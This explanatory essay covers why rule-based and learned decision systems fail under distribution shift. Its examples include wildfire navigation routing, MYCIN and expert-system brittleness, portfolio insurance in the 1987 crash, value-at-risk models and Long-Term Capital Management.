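# Why rule-based and learned decision systems fail in conditions outside their historical data

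## What it means for a system to meet conditions outside its data

A decision system is a procedure that turns inputs into an action or a recommendation. A bank uses one to decide how much its traders may risk, a hospital to decide which patients a doctor sees first, and a driverless car to decide when to brake. Such a system usually combines an estimate of something nobody can yet observe with a rule for acting on that estimate. In a rule-based system, people write the rules in if-then form. In a learned system, an algorithm produces the behaviour by fitting a model, which means setting its parameters from historical data. Many systems do both. Both kinds are based on past cases, drawn from an expert's memory or a dataset, and can keep producing answers long after conditions no longer resemble those cases. Engineers call a system brittle when its performance drops sharply outside the range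 of conditions its makers had in mind. Since the 1970s they have encountered brittleness in expert systems, banks' risk models, pandemic forecasts and driverless cars.

Google Maps is an everyday example of a system that combines a learned model with a rule, as Johann Lau, a Google product manager, described in *Google Maps 101* (2020). The model predicts traffic over the rest of a trip from historical speeds and live location data from phones. On one Northern California freeway, for example, traffic typically moves at 65 mph between six and seven in the morning and at 15 to 20 mph in the late afternoon. The rule then picks a route, favouring light traffic and paved, large, direct roads, and taking account of closures that local governments and drivers report. Google said its predicted arrival times were accurate for over 97% of trips.

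In December 2017, wildfires closed roads around Los Angeles, and thousands of residents were under evacuation orders. In a motion to the city council, councilmember Koretz (2017) wrote that navigation apps had recommended streets inside the evacuation areas because the data showed no traffic there. The traffic estimate may well have been correct, since people had left. The recommendations failed because they relied on an assumption that had held on nearly every earlier day, that an empty street is a good one to drive down.

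Nobody seems to have counted the drivers involved. The motion gives no number, and Carrier Management (2017), an insurance trade outlet, reported only that some had posted about it on Twitter. In CBS News' *Navigation apps could pose risk in California wildfires*, a police spokesman clarified that drivers could keep using the apps, with caution near the fires. The episode therefore illustrates a mechanism but is little evidence of how often it does harm.

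A rule with no fitted parameters can fail in the same way as the app. Suppose a taxi office instead uses a printed card that reads, "If freeway traffic drops below 20 mph, take the canyon road." A driver who follows it ends up in the same fire, because whoever wrote the card was thinking of ordinary traffic jams, when the canyon was not burning. Someone reading the card might notice the missing exception, but the same assumption is harder to see in a fitted model, where it is spread across thousands of numbers.

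### Four ways to leave the data

Distribution shift is any change between the conditions a system's makers built it on and the conditions in which it is used. Two quantities help sort the cases. P(x) is how often each input x occurs, and P(y|x) is the probability of an outcome y given x. For the app, x includes the hour and the speed of phones along each road, and y is how the trip goes.

Some failures involve no shift, only an event that is rare in the data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a traffic sign that appears in so few training images that the model may never learn it. More pictures of the sign would probably fix that. Weather forecasters similarly distinguish extremes from records. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori,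 Lau and colleagues, 2026) notes that a heatwave at the 99th percentile may have many counterparts in several decades of data, while a record-breaking one has none. Whether an event is a record also depends on the region considered. Two AI weather models forecast the 2024 Dubai rainfall up to eight days ahead, although it was roughly twice the largest amount in the region's training data. Researchers who studied the case attribute this to similar storms elsewhere in the models' global training data.

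A change in P(x), which statisticians call covariate shift, alters the mix of inputs but not the correct output for each one. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a camera system trained on daytime pictures and used at night. A pedestrian should still be labelled a pedestrian, but the pixels are of a kind that was rare in the training data. The system can fail because a model fitted to one stretch of a curve may be badly wrong on the next.

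In concept shift, P(y|x) changes, so a familiar input no longer predicts the same outcome. The empty street in the evacuation zone is an example. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) describes another at traffic lights, where the same count of waiting cars can lead to very different traffic over the next few minutes once the wider pattern has changed. In tabular data, the cause is usually a missing variable or a hidden common cause, according to *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024). In Los Angeles, the missing variable was fire. After such a shift, the old data may help little with the new situation, however many rows it has.

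Whether a shift is a change in P(x) or in P(y|x) can depend on what the system measures. Lau reports that worldwide traffic fell by up to 50% when lockdowns began in early 2020. This was mostly a change in P(x) for a model that takes traffic volume as an input, but a change in P(y|x) for a model whose only input is the time of day, because roads that used to be jammed at five in the afternoon were now open. Google responded by prioritizing patterns from the previous two to four weeks and giving less weight to older ones.

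The frequency of each outcome can also shift, as when a disease becomes three times as common while its symptoms stay the same. This changes both how common the symptoms are and how likely a patient with them is to have the disease, but in a known way. *Shift Happens* (2021) describes how to use Bayes' theorem to calculate the new probabilities from the old ones, given the new rates. Concept shift has no such formula because nobody knows yet how the relationship between inputs and outcomes has changed.

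The last departure is a state that the system has no way to represent, so in the notation above there is no x to put in. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a Chinese traffic sign shown to a car developed for Europe. A classifier that must choose from a list of European signs has no right answer available. Similarly, a risk model built on daily price changes can represent a fall of 5% or 50%, but not a day without a price. US stock markets had four such trading days in a row in September 2001.

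From here on, an out-of-distribution event means one that the process behind the historical data would never, or almost never, have produced. The Chinese sign meets this definition, but the rare European sign does not.

### Bad forecasts, bad actions and silent failure

A wrong estimate and a wrong action can each occur without the other. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguished a forecast's quality, or how well it matches what then happens, from its value, or how much it benefits people who act on it. ECMWF, the European weather forecasting centre, explains the link between quality and value with a hypothetical user who can pay a cost C to avoid a loss L. If the loss would otherwise occur with probability p, doing nothing costs pL on average, so paying makes sense when p is greater than C/L.

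A farmer can spend $1,000 to protect a $50,000 crop from frost, so protection is worth buying when the chance of frost is above 2%. A forecast of 1% when the true chance is 3% leads the farmer to leave the crop unprotected, which is the wrong decision. A forecast of 30% when the true chance is 60% is a much larger error but does no harm, because the farmer protects the crop either way. A calibrated probability (one that matches how often the event occurs) does not guarantee a good action either, because the farmer may misjudge the crop's value.

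The ranking of two forecasting models can reverse depending on the user's costs. Messori and colleagues describe a study of temperature and wind extremes in which a physics-based model was worth more where protection was cheap relative to the loss, because it caught more of the events, while an AI model was worth more where protection was expensive, because it raised fewer false alarms. For the navigation app, a better estimate of travel time would have made no difference in the evacuation zone, because its rule did not take fire into account.

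Failures also differ in whether anyone notices them. A loud failure stops the system, prints an error or visibly lowers its stated confidence, and a person can then take over. A silent failure is a wrong output with no error message and no drop in stated confidence. Part of Koretz's complaint was that the failure was silent, since users had no way of knowing whether a suggested route lay in a fire's path. A system may fail either way when it meets a state it cannot represent, depending on a small choice by the programmer. When the market is shut, software that requires a price for every day will crash, while software that fills the gap with the previous day's price will record no price change.

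Adding the missing variable to a system can help expose failures that would otherwise go unnoticed. Google now displays an alert when a driver picks a route into an area affected by a wildfire or another crisis. For a wildfire, the alert depends on how quickly somebody can map the fire. Carrier Management reported that in 2017 Waze, another navigation app, had marked about 150 road segments as closed and still could not keep up.

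Concept shift is the hardest kind to detect because the inputs, and therefore the predictions, can look the same while the outcomes change. *Explanation Shift* (2023) notes that monitoring inputs and predictions is not enough to detect every change, and cites theorems on the limits of predicting when a model will get worse. Detecting a shift that changes only the outcomes requires waiting for those outcomes or having information that the model lacks.

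### How much a clean record can rule out

Suppose an analyst has records for 2,500 trading days, about ten years, and no long market closure began on any of them. The probability that one begins on a given day may still be above zero, and the rule of three gives an upper limit for it.

Call the daily probability of a closure p. If days are independent, the chance of n clean days in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a record this clean would turn up only 5% of the time:

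(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended that surgeons reporting complication rates of zero use the formula when n is above 30. Winkler, Smith and Fryback note in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that the approximation is very accurate for large n.

For 2,500 days the bound is 3/2,500, or 0.12% a day. With about 250 trading days in a year, that is 0.3 closures a year, so ten years without a closure are statistically compatible with a rate of roughly one every three years.

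The figure is an upper limit and a poor estimate of the true rate, but the record is little help in distinguishing between more plausible rates. If closures came once every 30 years on average, a decade would pass without one about 72% of the time. To lower the limit to one closure a century, the analyst would need 75,000 days without a closure, or 300 years of trading. Closures are also only one kind of event that could be missing from the data. Twenty unrelated hazards that each occur once every 30 years on average will together produce an event about every 18 months.

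The calculation makes the data look more informative than they are because it assumes that the probability is the same every day and that the days are independent. Counting years instead of days hardly matters, since ten years without a closure, taken as ten observations, give a ceiling of about 26% a year, which is nearly the same rate. The bound is misleading when the risk depends on conditions that last longer than the record. If closures happen mainly in wartime, ten years of peace are closer to a single observation, and the bound applies only to peacetime. The calculation also assumes that the analyst did not pick those ten years because they were quiet, and that the future comes from the same process as the past, which is the assumption in doubt here.

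The count of zero also leaves out everything else the analyst knows. Winkler, Smith and Fryback argue for including such knowledge explicitly in the calculation, as a prior probability. Here that knowledge might come from older records or from an exchange's rules on when to close.

### The answers on offer

No method is guaranteed to behave well in arbitrary new conditions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states that a system can succeed outside its training data only if some relation holds between the old conditions and the new ones. Engineers and regulators have tried five main approaches, which differ in the relation they assume.

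The most direct remedy is to cover more cases by collecting more data, generating artificial examples, or running a stress test, which calculates what a system would do or lose in a chosen extreme scenario, regardless of its probability. The 300 years of trading show why collecting data is not enough on its own. Google's lockdown fix used less history instead, because the older patterns had stopped being informative.

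Another approach is to build causes into the system. Physics-based weather models solve equations of motion, so they are not limited to the range of past data. Messori and colleagues find that these models keep an advantage on record-breaking events. In the most comprehensive test they cite, one physics-based model beat several AI models on heat, cold and wind records, although the AI models mostly did better across all days. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) dispute the comparison in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*. The AI models in such tests aim to predict the average of the possible outcomes, and averaging plays down extremes, while the physics-based run is a single possible outcome.

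Wessel and colleagues instead compared whole sets of forecasts for 2022. Between 39% and 45% of heat records exceeded every forecast in the physics-based set, compared with 9% to 21% for two AI sets. A standard statistical correction reduced the physics-based figure to between 9% and 16%, which suggests that much of the gap probably came from a correctable bias and too narrow a spread of forecasts. The records were also local, and as with the Dubai rain, similar heat may appear elsewhere in the global data. The case that modelling causes helps in forecasting unprecedented weather is therefore weaker than it looked, at least for heat, and is still open for events with no counterpart anywhere.

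Some designers prefer simple rules with few fitted parameters. They think such rules have fewer ways to depend on accidents of the past and that people can read them. The taxi card shows that this approach has limits.

A system can detect unfamiliar inputs by comparing each new input with the historical ones. When an input looks strange, the system switches to a fallback, a simpler or safer behaviour such as slowing down or calling a person. This helps with the night-time camera, but much less with the empty street, because the street looked normal.

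The remaining option is to reduce the damage with a hard limit, a fixed bound on actions that applies whatever the model recommends, such as a trading halt or a maximum order size. An app can block every route into an area under an evacuation order using only a current map of the order, without forecasting traffic or fire. The drawback is that on ordinary days the same limit stops actions that would have turned out fine.

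## Expert systems and the limits of written rules in the 1970s and 1980s

In the 1970s, researchers began writing programs, which they called expert systems, that stored a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules. One of the best known is MYCIN, which physicians and computer scientists at Stanford University built to advise doctors on antibiotics for bacterial infections of the blood and, later, for meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain. *Major Lessons from This Work* (1984), the closing chapter of the team's book on the project, reports that MYCIN had about 450 rules and another 1,000 facts in tables. People wrote the rules, but past cases shaped them, because the team drew on specialists' experience, published case series and the records of three hospitals.

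### How a production rule works

A production rule is an if-then rule. A production system consists of a set of these rules, a working memory that holds the facts of the current case, and an interpreter that applies the rules to the facts. *The Organization of Expert Systems* (Stefik, Aikins and colleagues, 1982) gives an example from MYCIN. If a patient has primary bacteremia (bacteria in the blood), the culture came from a normally sterile site, and the organism probably entered through the gut, then there is suggestive evidence, with a weight of 0.7, that the organism is *Bacteroides*.

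The doctor's answers go into working memory. In the matching step, the interpreter compares the "if" part of each rule with those facts. Several rules may match at once, so the interpreter needs a policy for choosing between them, which programmers call conflict resolution. The simplest policy, according to *The Origin of Rule-Based Systems*, an earlier chapter of the Stanford book, is to take the first match in a fixed order. The chosen rule then fires, meaning that the interpreter carries out its "then" part. Here it writes "*Bacteroides*, 0.7" into working memory. That new fact may complete the "if" part of another rule, so the cycle repeats until no more rules match.

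MYCIN ran this process backwards. It started from a goal, such as finding which organisms needed treatment, looked up every rule that could help reach it, and asked the doctor for the facts those rules required. It had little need for conflict resolution because it tried all the relevant rules and combined their weights.

The weights, called certainty factors, run from −1 to +1. For evidence e in favour of a hypothesis h, the factor is roughly the share of the remaining doubt that the evidence removes:

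CF ≈ (P(h|e) − P(h)) / (1 − P(h))

If a specialist would put the chance of *Bacteroides* at 20% before seeing the evidence and 76% afterwards, MYCIN's certainty factor for that evidence is (0.76 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.20), or 0.7. Two factors a and b in favour of the same conclusion combine as a + b(1 − a), so 0.7 and 0.4 make 0.82. MYCIN ignored conclusions that did not get above 0.2, so it would ignore one supported only by two rules worth 0.1 each, which combine to 0.19. The totals were not calibrated probabilities, and the team conceded that its experts had mixed the likelihood of an organism with the danger of leaving it untreated.

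### MYCIN against the physicians

In two early trials, specialists reviewed MYCIN's advice on 15 patients with blood infections and approved of about 75% of it. The team was unsure how to interpret this figure, according to *The Problem of Evaluation*, another chapter of the book. Specialists disagree with each other, so 75% might have been close to the highest approval possible, and the reviewers may have judged the advice more harshly because they knew it came from a computer.

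In the third trial, reported in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979), a physician who did not know how MYCIN worked chose ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital. For each case, MYCIN, five Stanford infectious disease faculty, a specialist in training, a resident and a medical student prescribed treatment from the same written summary. The tenth prescription was the treatment the patient had actually received. Eight specialists from other institutions then judged all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one prescriber was a program.

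| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings (out of 80) | Cases where a majority approved (out of 10) | Cases where the drugs missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Specialist in training | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Actual treatment | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Five faculty, average | 55.5% | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN came first with 52 acceptable ratings, two more than the best-rated faculty member. The differences among the ten prescribers were statistically significant overall, but the low scores of the student and resident may largely explain this, and Yu and colleagues reported no separate test of MYCIN against the faculty. The result supports the claim that MYCIN prescribed about as well as specialists. MYCIN also used drugs sparingly. Like MYCIN, the hospital's doctors had missed no treatable organism, but they gave two or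 three drugs in eight of the ten cases, and in six of those eight, one drug or none would have been enough.

All ten patients in the trial had meningitis, which MYCIN's rules covered, so the trial did not test how the program performed on anything else. The team never ran its planned test on hospital wards. By the time it stopped developing the infection rules in 1978, it had learned that doctors did not want to type answers to 50 or 60 questions and that hospitals did not have the computers to run the program. The only evidence of how MYCIN performed outside its range comes from single cases that people typed in to see what would happen.

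### Cholera and other cases outside the rules

John McCarthy, a Stanford computer scientist, had argued since 1958 that programs need common sense. In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984), he described what happens when a user tells MYCIN that a patient has the cholera bacterium in the intestines. The program recommends two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The antibiotic would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die of fluid loss long before the two weeks were up.

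MYCIN had not malfunctioned, since it had an entry for the organism and a drug that worked against it. But its variables could stand only for such things as bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection and drugs, and not for illness or death. In the lecture's section on common sense knowledge, McCarthy adds that MYCIN did not predict what a treatment would do to the patient, so it could not compare how fast the drug worked with how fast the disease progressed.

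MYCIN gave no warning of this failure. It did stop with the message "unrecognized response" when a user typed in a bacterium missing from its list of 120 organisms. The bacterium behind Legionnaires' disease was missing because doctors came to understand the disease only after the team had finished the program. But MYCIN accepted a familiar name even in an unfamiliar setting. McCarthy also told it that a culture from a male patient had come from amniotic fluid, and the program accepted this. It had a rule that male patients are not pregnant, but evidently nothing connecting amniotic fluid with pregnancy.

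These anecdotes come from a critic who was looking for failures, and they involved no real patients. Cholera was also not among the infections MYCIN was meant for. McCarthy expected a physician to realise that the diarrhoea needed treatment, and thought the program did reasonably well if its user had common sense and understood its limits. But safety then depends on the user's own knowledge, and a doctor who asks for advice about an unfamiliar disease may be least able to notice what the advice leaves out.

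### The reasons left out of the rules

Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) argued in *Expert Systems* that programs like MYCIN contain knowledge specialised for one task, but that their builders often do not write down the limits of that knowledge. MYCIN had no model of how diseases cause symptoms or how treatments cure them, so it could not work out when a rule no longer applied.

William Clancey, another Stanford researcher, found the same gap while trying to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (Clancey, 1981) discusses a rule against prescribing tetracycline to children under eight. The drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. A doctor who knows this can break the rule when the infection may kill the child, since blackened teeth are the lesser harm. MYCIN could not weigh those harms because the rule included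 only the child's age and the drug.

When Clancey's group asked physicians to justify rules they followed, the physicians often could not, or answered slowly and tentatively. The steps between the facts and the conclusion are usually the same from one patient to the next, so experienced doctors don't need to go through them. This observation from the MYCIN literature is useful for understanding failures in unfamiliar conditions, because rules tend to leave out whatever stayed constant across past cases, and a new case may be unusual because one of those constants has changed. The navigation apps in Los Angeles did not account for fire when choosing routes for much the same reason.

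Some conditions in the rules were not medical. One rule treats alcoholism as evidence for two kinds of bacteria in meningitis, but only in patients older than 17. Clancey explains that the age limit reflects a social assumption that children are not alcoholics. It also keeps the program from asking doctors whether a child is an alcoholic. Nobody could tell from the rule whether 17 was a medical threshold, and the program would not count heavy drinking as evidence in a 16-year-old.

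Clancey gives a real example, a fungal meningitis that people normally caught by travelling to California's San Joaquin Valley. One year, freak winds carried the organism to the San Francisco Bay Area, and people who had not been to the valley caught the disease. In the terms of the previous section, this was concept shift, because the same patient history now went with a different chance of disease. Someone who knows that the organism travels through the air can make sense of such cases, but a rule that links the disease to travel will mislead. Clancey uses the example to argue about what rules can do and does not report running these patients through MYCIN.

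### Why the list of exceptions never ends

Adding the missing conditions does not fully fix a rule, because exceptions can need exceptions of their own. The tetracycline rule could get an exception for life-threatening infections, but that exception should not apply if another drug would work, unless the child is allergic to the other drug, and so on. No finite list of conditions guarantees that a rule about the real world will hold, which McCarthy called the qualification problem. His 1980 paper gives the example of crossing a river by rowboat, which works unless the oars are missing, are broken or do not fit the rowlocks, or any number of other things have gone wrong.

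People assume things are normal until they hear otherwise. Ordinary logic does not allow this, because adding a fact never cancels a conclusion that already followed. McCarthy's alternative, called circumscription, has a program assume that there are only as many exceptions as its facts require. The lecture's section on common sense reasoning gives the example of birds. A programmer states that birds fly, later adds that penguins and ostriches do not, and can keep adding exceptions, and exceptions to those exceptions, without rewriting anything.

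This makes the list much easier to maintain and lets a program act before the list is complete. But it cannot supply an exception that nobody has entered, so a program whose list omits kiwis will still conclude that they fly.

### Three proposed remedies

Douglas Lenat, who started the Cyc project in Texas in 1984, thought expert systems were brittle because they contained too little knowledge. In a 1986 article with Mayank Prakash and Mary Shepherd, Lenat argued that people deal with surprises by falling back on more general knowledge and drawing analogies with distant subjects. To do either, a program would need a huge store of everyday facts, which people would have to enter by hand. With enough of these facts, a medical program might infer that a two-week course of tablets would not help a patient who will die on the third day.

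McCarthy doubted that production rules were the right form for such facts. People who know that colliding objects make a noise can use that fact to make a noise, avoid making one or explain one, whereas a production rule ties a fact to a single procedure. Cyc mostly used a logical language instead. Lenat led the work until his death in 2023, and the project's staff entered millions of statements. Cyc found paying customers, but Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus noted in a 2015 review that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of what it could do. There is therefore little public evidence on whether the added knowledge made it less brittle.

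John Holland of the University of Michigan wanted programs to find their own rules. In his "Escaping Brittleness" (1986), each rule has a strength based on the reward it has earned. When several rules match a situation, they bid for control, and stronger or more specific rules bid more. The winners transfer strength equal to their bids to the rules that set up the situation, so credit passes back along the chain. From time to time a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on evolution, recombines the strong rules and discards weak ones. A general rule can then handle most cases while a more specific one outbids it on the exceptions.

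Nobody has to list those exceptions in advance, but the system usually has to get them wrong before it learns them, which for cholera would mean losing patients. Researchers also had trouble keeping long chains of rules stable, and interest had faded by the early 1990s. Stewart Wilson revived the approach in 1995 with a version that favours rules that predict reward accurately, and it remains a small research field. Other forms of reinforcement learning became far more important.

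The third idea was to reason from first principles. Bobrow and colleagues describe Sophie, a program that worked out what an electronic device should do from how its parts behave. If the device's real output differed, Sophie used the same knowledge to suggest which part had broken, so no expert needed to have seen that fault before. In 1986 such programs were too slow for large practical problems, but by 1999 NASA could test one in space. The program, Livingstone, used a model of the Deep Space 1 probe's components to diagnose simulated faults.

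The human body is harder to model than a spacecraft, which engineers design and have drawings for. Stefik and colleagues point out that nobody fully understands the body, and a diagnostician may have to combine partial models that do not quite agree. Clancey also thought that a student who always reasoned from causes would be slow at ordinary cases. Experts use shortcuts for routine work and return to the underlying principles when a case makes no sense. This suggests keeping the rules and adding a causal model for cases the rules cannot handle.

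### What written rules do well

Written rules worked best where the builders controlled what could happen. Digital Equipment Corporation used a program called R1, later XCON, to check customers' computer orders and work out how the parts fitted together. Bobrow and colleagues reported that it configured more than 97% of orders for one family of machines. This took over 50 person-years of work, during which the program grew from about 750 rules to about 3,500. Roughly 35% of the added rules dealt with new types of machine. The company introduced these machines itself and had staff to update the rules. Bobrow and colleagues advised against building expert systems for tasks that depend heavily on common sense.

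People can also read rules, at least individually. *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form* reports that MYCIN's medical experts could easily examine and criticise single rules. Users could ask the program which rule lay behind one of its questions. But the team declined to publish the full set for doctors and students because the rules left out too many causes and were "not readable as text". Still, when MYCIN gave bad advice, someone could trace it to particular rules and change them.

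Testing has a similar limit. Software can check a rule set for gaps and overlaps, but the team found that this was not enough and that running real cases was the best test. No team can run every possible case, because there are more than three billion ways to choose six likely causes from 120 organisms.

The strongest argument for written rules is that designers can program a system to give no answer. A program can stop when no rule matches, but this would not have helped with cholera, where the rules did match. A better safeguard is a rule that limits the system's scope, such as giving no advice if the infection is not in the blood or the membranes around the brain. Designers can write this rule without knowing about cholera or any other exception, because they only need to know what the system is for. They can make learned models abstain too, but they usually have to estimate where the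 familiar cases end.

A scope rule excludes some patients the program would have treated correctly, and it also misses changes within the permitted range. The Bay Area patients had meningitis, so the rule would have admitted them.

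## Market risk models fitted to past prices, 1987 to 2000

Pension funds in the 1980s also followed written rules, some of which relied on estimates from past prices. One such rule, portfolio insurance, set how much a fund held in stocks and cash at each level of the market. The fund sold stocks after a fall and bought them back after a rise, aiming to share in a rising market while limiting losses to a chosen amount.

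### How portfolio insurance worked

The rule imitates a put option, a contract that lets its owner sell at a fixed price however far the market falls. Because the rule sells low and buys high, it loses a little each time the market reverses, and these losses replace the price of the option. Vendors expected the losses to total less than the cost of a real put, according to stories.finance's *Investigating the 1987 Stock Market Crash*. They would be right only if prices proved less volatile than option sellers expected, and past prices were the main guide to future volatility.

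Suppose a fund has $100 million and wants to keep at least $80 million, which leaves a cushion of $20 million. In a simplified version of the rule, it holds four times the cushion in stocks, or $80 million. If stocks fall 10%, the fund loses $8 million and the cushion shrinks to $12 million. The fund should now hold $48 million in stocks but has $72 million, so it sells $24 million. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), the official inquiry into the 1987 crash, found that typical models required selling about as much, more than 20% of a portfolio after a 10% fall.

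If the fund can trade at every price on the way down, an assumption called continuous trading, its cushion keeps shrinking but never runs out. If stocks drop by more than 25% before the fund manages to sell any, it loses more than $20 million and its value falls below the floor. This can happen even without a single sudden drop, if the fund tries to sell as prices fall and cannot find buyers.

Most portfolio insurers traded index futures, contracts whose value follows a stock index, because these were quicker and cheaper to sell than the stocks. Pension funds that adopted portfolio insurance typically put more money into stocks as the market rose because they thought they could sell quickly. The value of assets under portfolio insurance more than quadrupled during 1987, to between $60 billion and $90 billion.

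### The crash of 19 October 1987

Between Wednesday 14 and Friday 16 October 1987, a poor trade figure and a proposal to end tax benefits for takeovers set off a 10% fall in stock prices. Under their models, portfolio insurers should have sold at least $12 billion by Friday's close, but they had sold less than $4 billion. Over the weekend, one adviser told a client to sell 70% of its remaining stocks on Monday. Other traders could work out how much the insurers still had to sell, and sold first in the hope of buying back at lower prices.

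On Monday the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 508 points, or 22.6%, and futures on the S&P 500 index fell 29%. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms used records of individual trades to work out how much the large portfolio insurers had sold:

| Date (October 1987) | Insurers' futures sales | Share of identified futures sales, excluding market makers | Insurers' stock sales in New York |
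|---|---|---|---|
| Wednesday 14 | $0.5 billion | 14% | no figure |
| Thursday 15 | $1.0 billion | 19% | $0.3 billion |
| Friday 16 | $2.1 billion | 26% | $0.6 billion |
| Monday 19 | $4.0 billion | 43% | $1.7 billion |
| Tuesday 20 | $2.8 billion | 38% | $0.7 billion |

The selling spread from the futures market in Chicago to the stock market in New York through program trades, which are orders for whole baskets of stocks. Program selling came to $4 billion on Monday, almost 20% of the New York Stock Exchange's sales. About $1.7 billion came from index arbitrageurs, who bought the cheap futures and sold the matching stocks. Most of the other $2.3 billion came from portfolio insurers who had switched from selling futures to selling stocks.

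After about 2 p.m., delays in the exchange's automated order system drove some arbitrageurs away. Futures then fell far below the price of the stocks they represented, which discouraged people from buying stocks. The Dow lost almost 300 points in the last 75 minutes. Even so, the insurers sold only a fraction of the $20 billion to $30 billion that their formulas required over the whole episode.

Other official bodies blamed the insurers less. The futures regulator, the CFTC (1988), thought that investors had generally changed their view of what stocks were worth, and that selling by insurers and arbitrageurs explained at most the brief adjustment between futures and stock prices that resulted. In testimony for the Securities and Exchange Commission, Ruder (1988) named institutional selling as the largest direct factor in Monday's opening decline, but mainly blamed panic selling and a lack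 of buyers for what came later. London's stock index had already fallen 10% by midday on Monday, before New York opened. The insurers sold nearly $6 billion of stocks and futures, about 15% of the $41 billion traded.

Tuesday's trading supports the case against the portfolio insurers. The Chicago exchange suspended futures trading at 12:15 p.m., which shut out most insurers, and the Dow rose 125 points in 45 minutes. When futures reopened, the insurers resumed selling and the Dow lost almost 100 points in half an hour. The suspension also removed cheap futures as an alternative to buying stocks, so the insurers' absence does not fully explain the rise. The Dow later settled between 1,900 and 2,000, so between a third and a half of Monday's fall was temporary. A reasonable reading is that investors had reasons to pay less for stocks and mechanical selling made the fall much faster and deeper.

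### Value at risk and two ways to compute it

In the 1990s banks adopted a common measure of potential losses called value at risk, or VaR. It is the loss that, according to a model, a portfolio has only a stated small probability of exceeding over a stated period. For example, a 95% one-day VaR of $100 million means a 5% chance of losing more than that over the next day (Glasserman, *Value at Risk (A)*, 1999). One figure can cover stocks, bonds, currencies and options together. J.P. Morgan published its method, RiskMetrics, with free data in October 1994, and regulators soon let banks use VaR to calculate how much capital to hold against trading losses.

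Historical simulation takes the price changes of, say, the last 250 trading days, applies each day's changes to today's portfolio, and sorts the 250 resulting gains and losses. The 25th-worst result is the VaR at the 10% level. Bookstaber (2009), who had managed risk at Morgan Stanley and Salomon Brothers, explained this calculation to a committee of the US Congress in *Testimony of Richard Bookstaber*.

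The method needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but its estimate of a one-day loss cannot exceed the worst loss in its window. In the year up to Friday 16 October 1987, the worst one-day loss for a fund that held the Dow stocks was 4.6%, on that Friday. The VaR for Monday based on that year could not have been above 4.6%, whatever probability an analyst had chosen, and the actual loss was almost five times as large.

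A longer window of past prices includes more bad days, but also conditions that may no longer apply. Bookstaber imagines two assets that moved together for half the period and in opposite directions for the other half. Over the whole period they look unrelated, though they never were, so holding both seems safer than it is. *Return to RiskMetrics* (Mina and Xiao, 2001) describes a variant that rescales old price changes to match current volatility. This can produce losses larger than any on record, but only if volatility has already risen.

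RiskMetrics itself estimates volatility and assumes that the next day's return follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, with that volatility. It updates the estimate daily with an exponentially weighted formula:

σ²(t+1) = λσ²(t) + (1 − λ)r²(t)

Here σ²(t) is the variance (squared volatility) forecast for day t, r(t) is the actual return that day, and σ²(t+1) is the variance forecast for the next day. The decay factor λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old forecast to keep. J.P. Morgan's researchers looked for the values of λ that would have made forecast variances closest to actual squared returns. The best value differed between markets, but 0.94 worked well on average for daily forecasts and 0.97 for monthly ones.

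With λ at 0.94, the new variance is 94% of the old one plus 6% of the latest squared return. The last 112 days therefore carry 99.9% of the weight, or the last 227 days when λ is 0.97. The formula also needs a return for every day, and there is none when the market is closed.

Under the normal distribution, the 95% VaR is 1.65 times σ times the value of the portfolio. Suppose the model's estimate of the Dow's daily volatility was 1% on the evening before the bad week of October 1987. After falls of 3.8%, 2.4% and 4.6%, the estimate would have risen to about 1.8%, making the VaR for Monday about 3% of the portfolio's value. Monday's fall was still more than 12 times the updated volatility estimate, which is practically impossible under a normal distribution. The estimate would have risen to about 6% for Tuesday, after the loss had happened.

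### Long-Term Capital Management in 1998

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) opened in 1994 as a hedge fund, a private and lightly regulated investment fund. It grew out of a well-known trading group at Salomon Brothers, and its leaders included the finance theorists Robert Merton and Myron Scholes, as MacKenzie recounts in *Arbitrage*.

Many of the fund's positions were convergence trades. Two similar bonds may have slightly different prices because one is easier to sell. The fund would buy the cheaper bond, borrow and sell the more expensive one, and wait for the gap between their prices, called the spread, to narrow. It lost money if the spread widened. The profit on each trade was tiny relative to the trade's size, so the fund borrowed heavily to make the trades worthwhile.

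LTCM earned about 40% after fees in both 1995 and 1996, according to the President's Working Group on Financial Markets' *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999). At the end of 1997 it returned $2.7 billion to investors, reducing its capital to $4.8 billion, but it apparently did not reduce its positions. In August 1998 it had more than $125 billion in assets, over 25 times its capital at the start of the year. At that ratio, a 4% loss on assets would wipe out a fund's capital. LTCM also held derivatives with a face value of more than $1.4 trillion, although face value greatly overstates what a fund can lose.

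Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) had maintained that its fund was about as risky as an investment in the S&P 500 without borrowing. The fund seemed safe because spreads had been fairly stable and its positions in different countries had appeared unrelated. If a fund has N equal positions, each with volatility s, and every pair has correlation ρ, its total volatility is s√(N + N(N − 1)ρ). For 100 positions, this is 10s when ρ is zero, about 33s when ρ is 0.1, and 100s when ρ is 1. Assuming zero correlation when the true value is 0.1 therefore understates the fund's volatility by a factor of about three.

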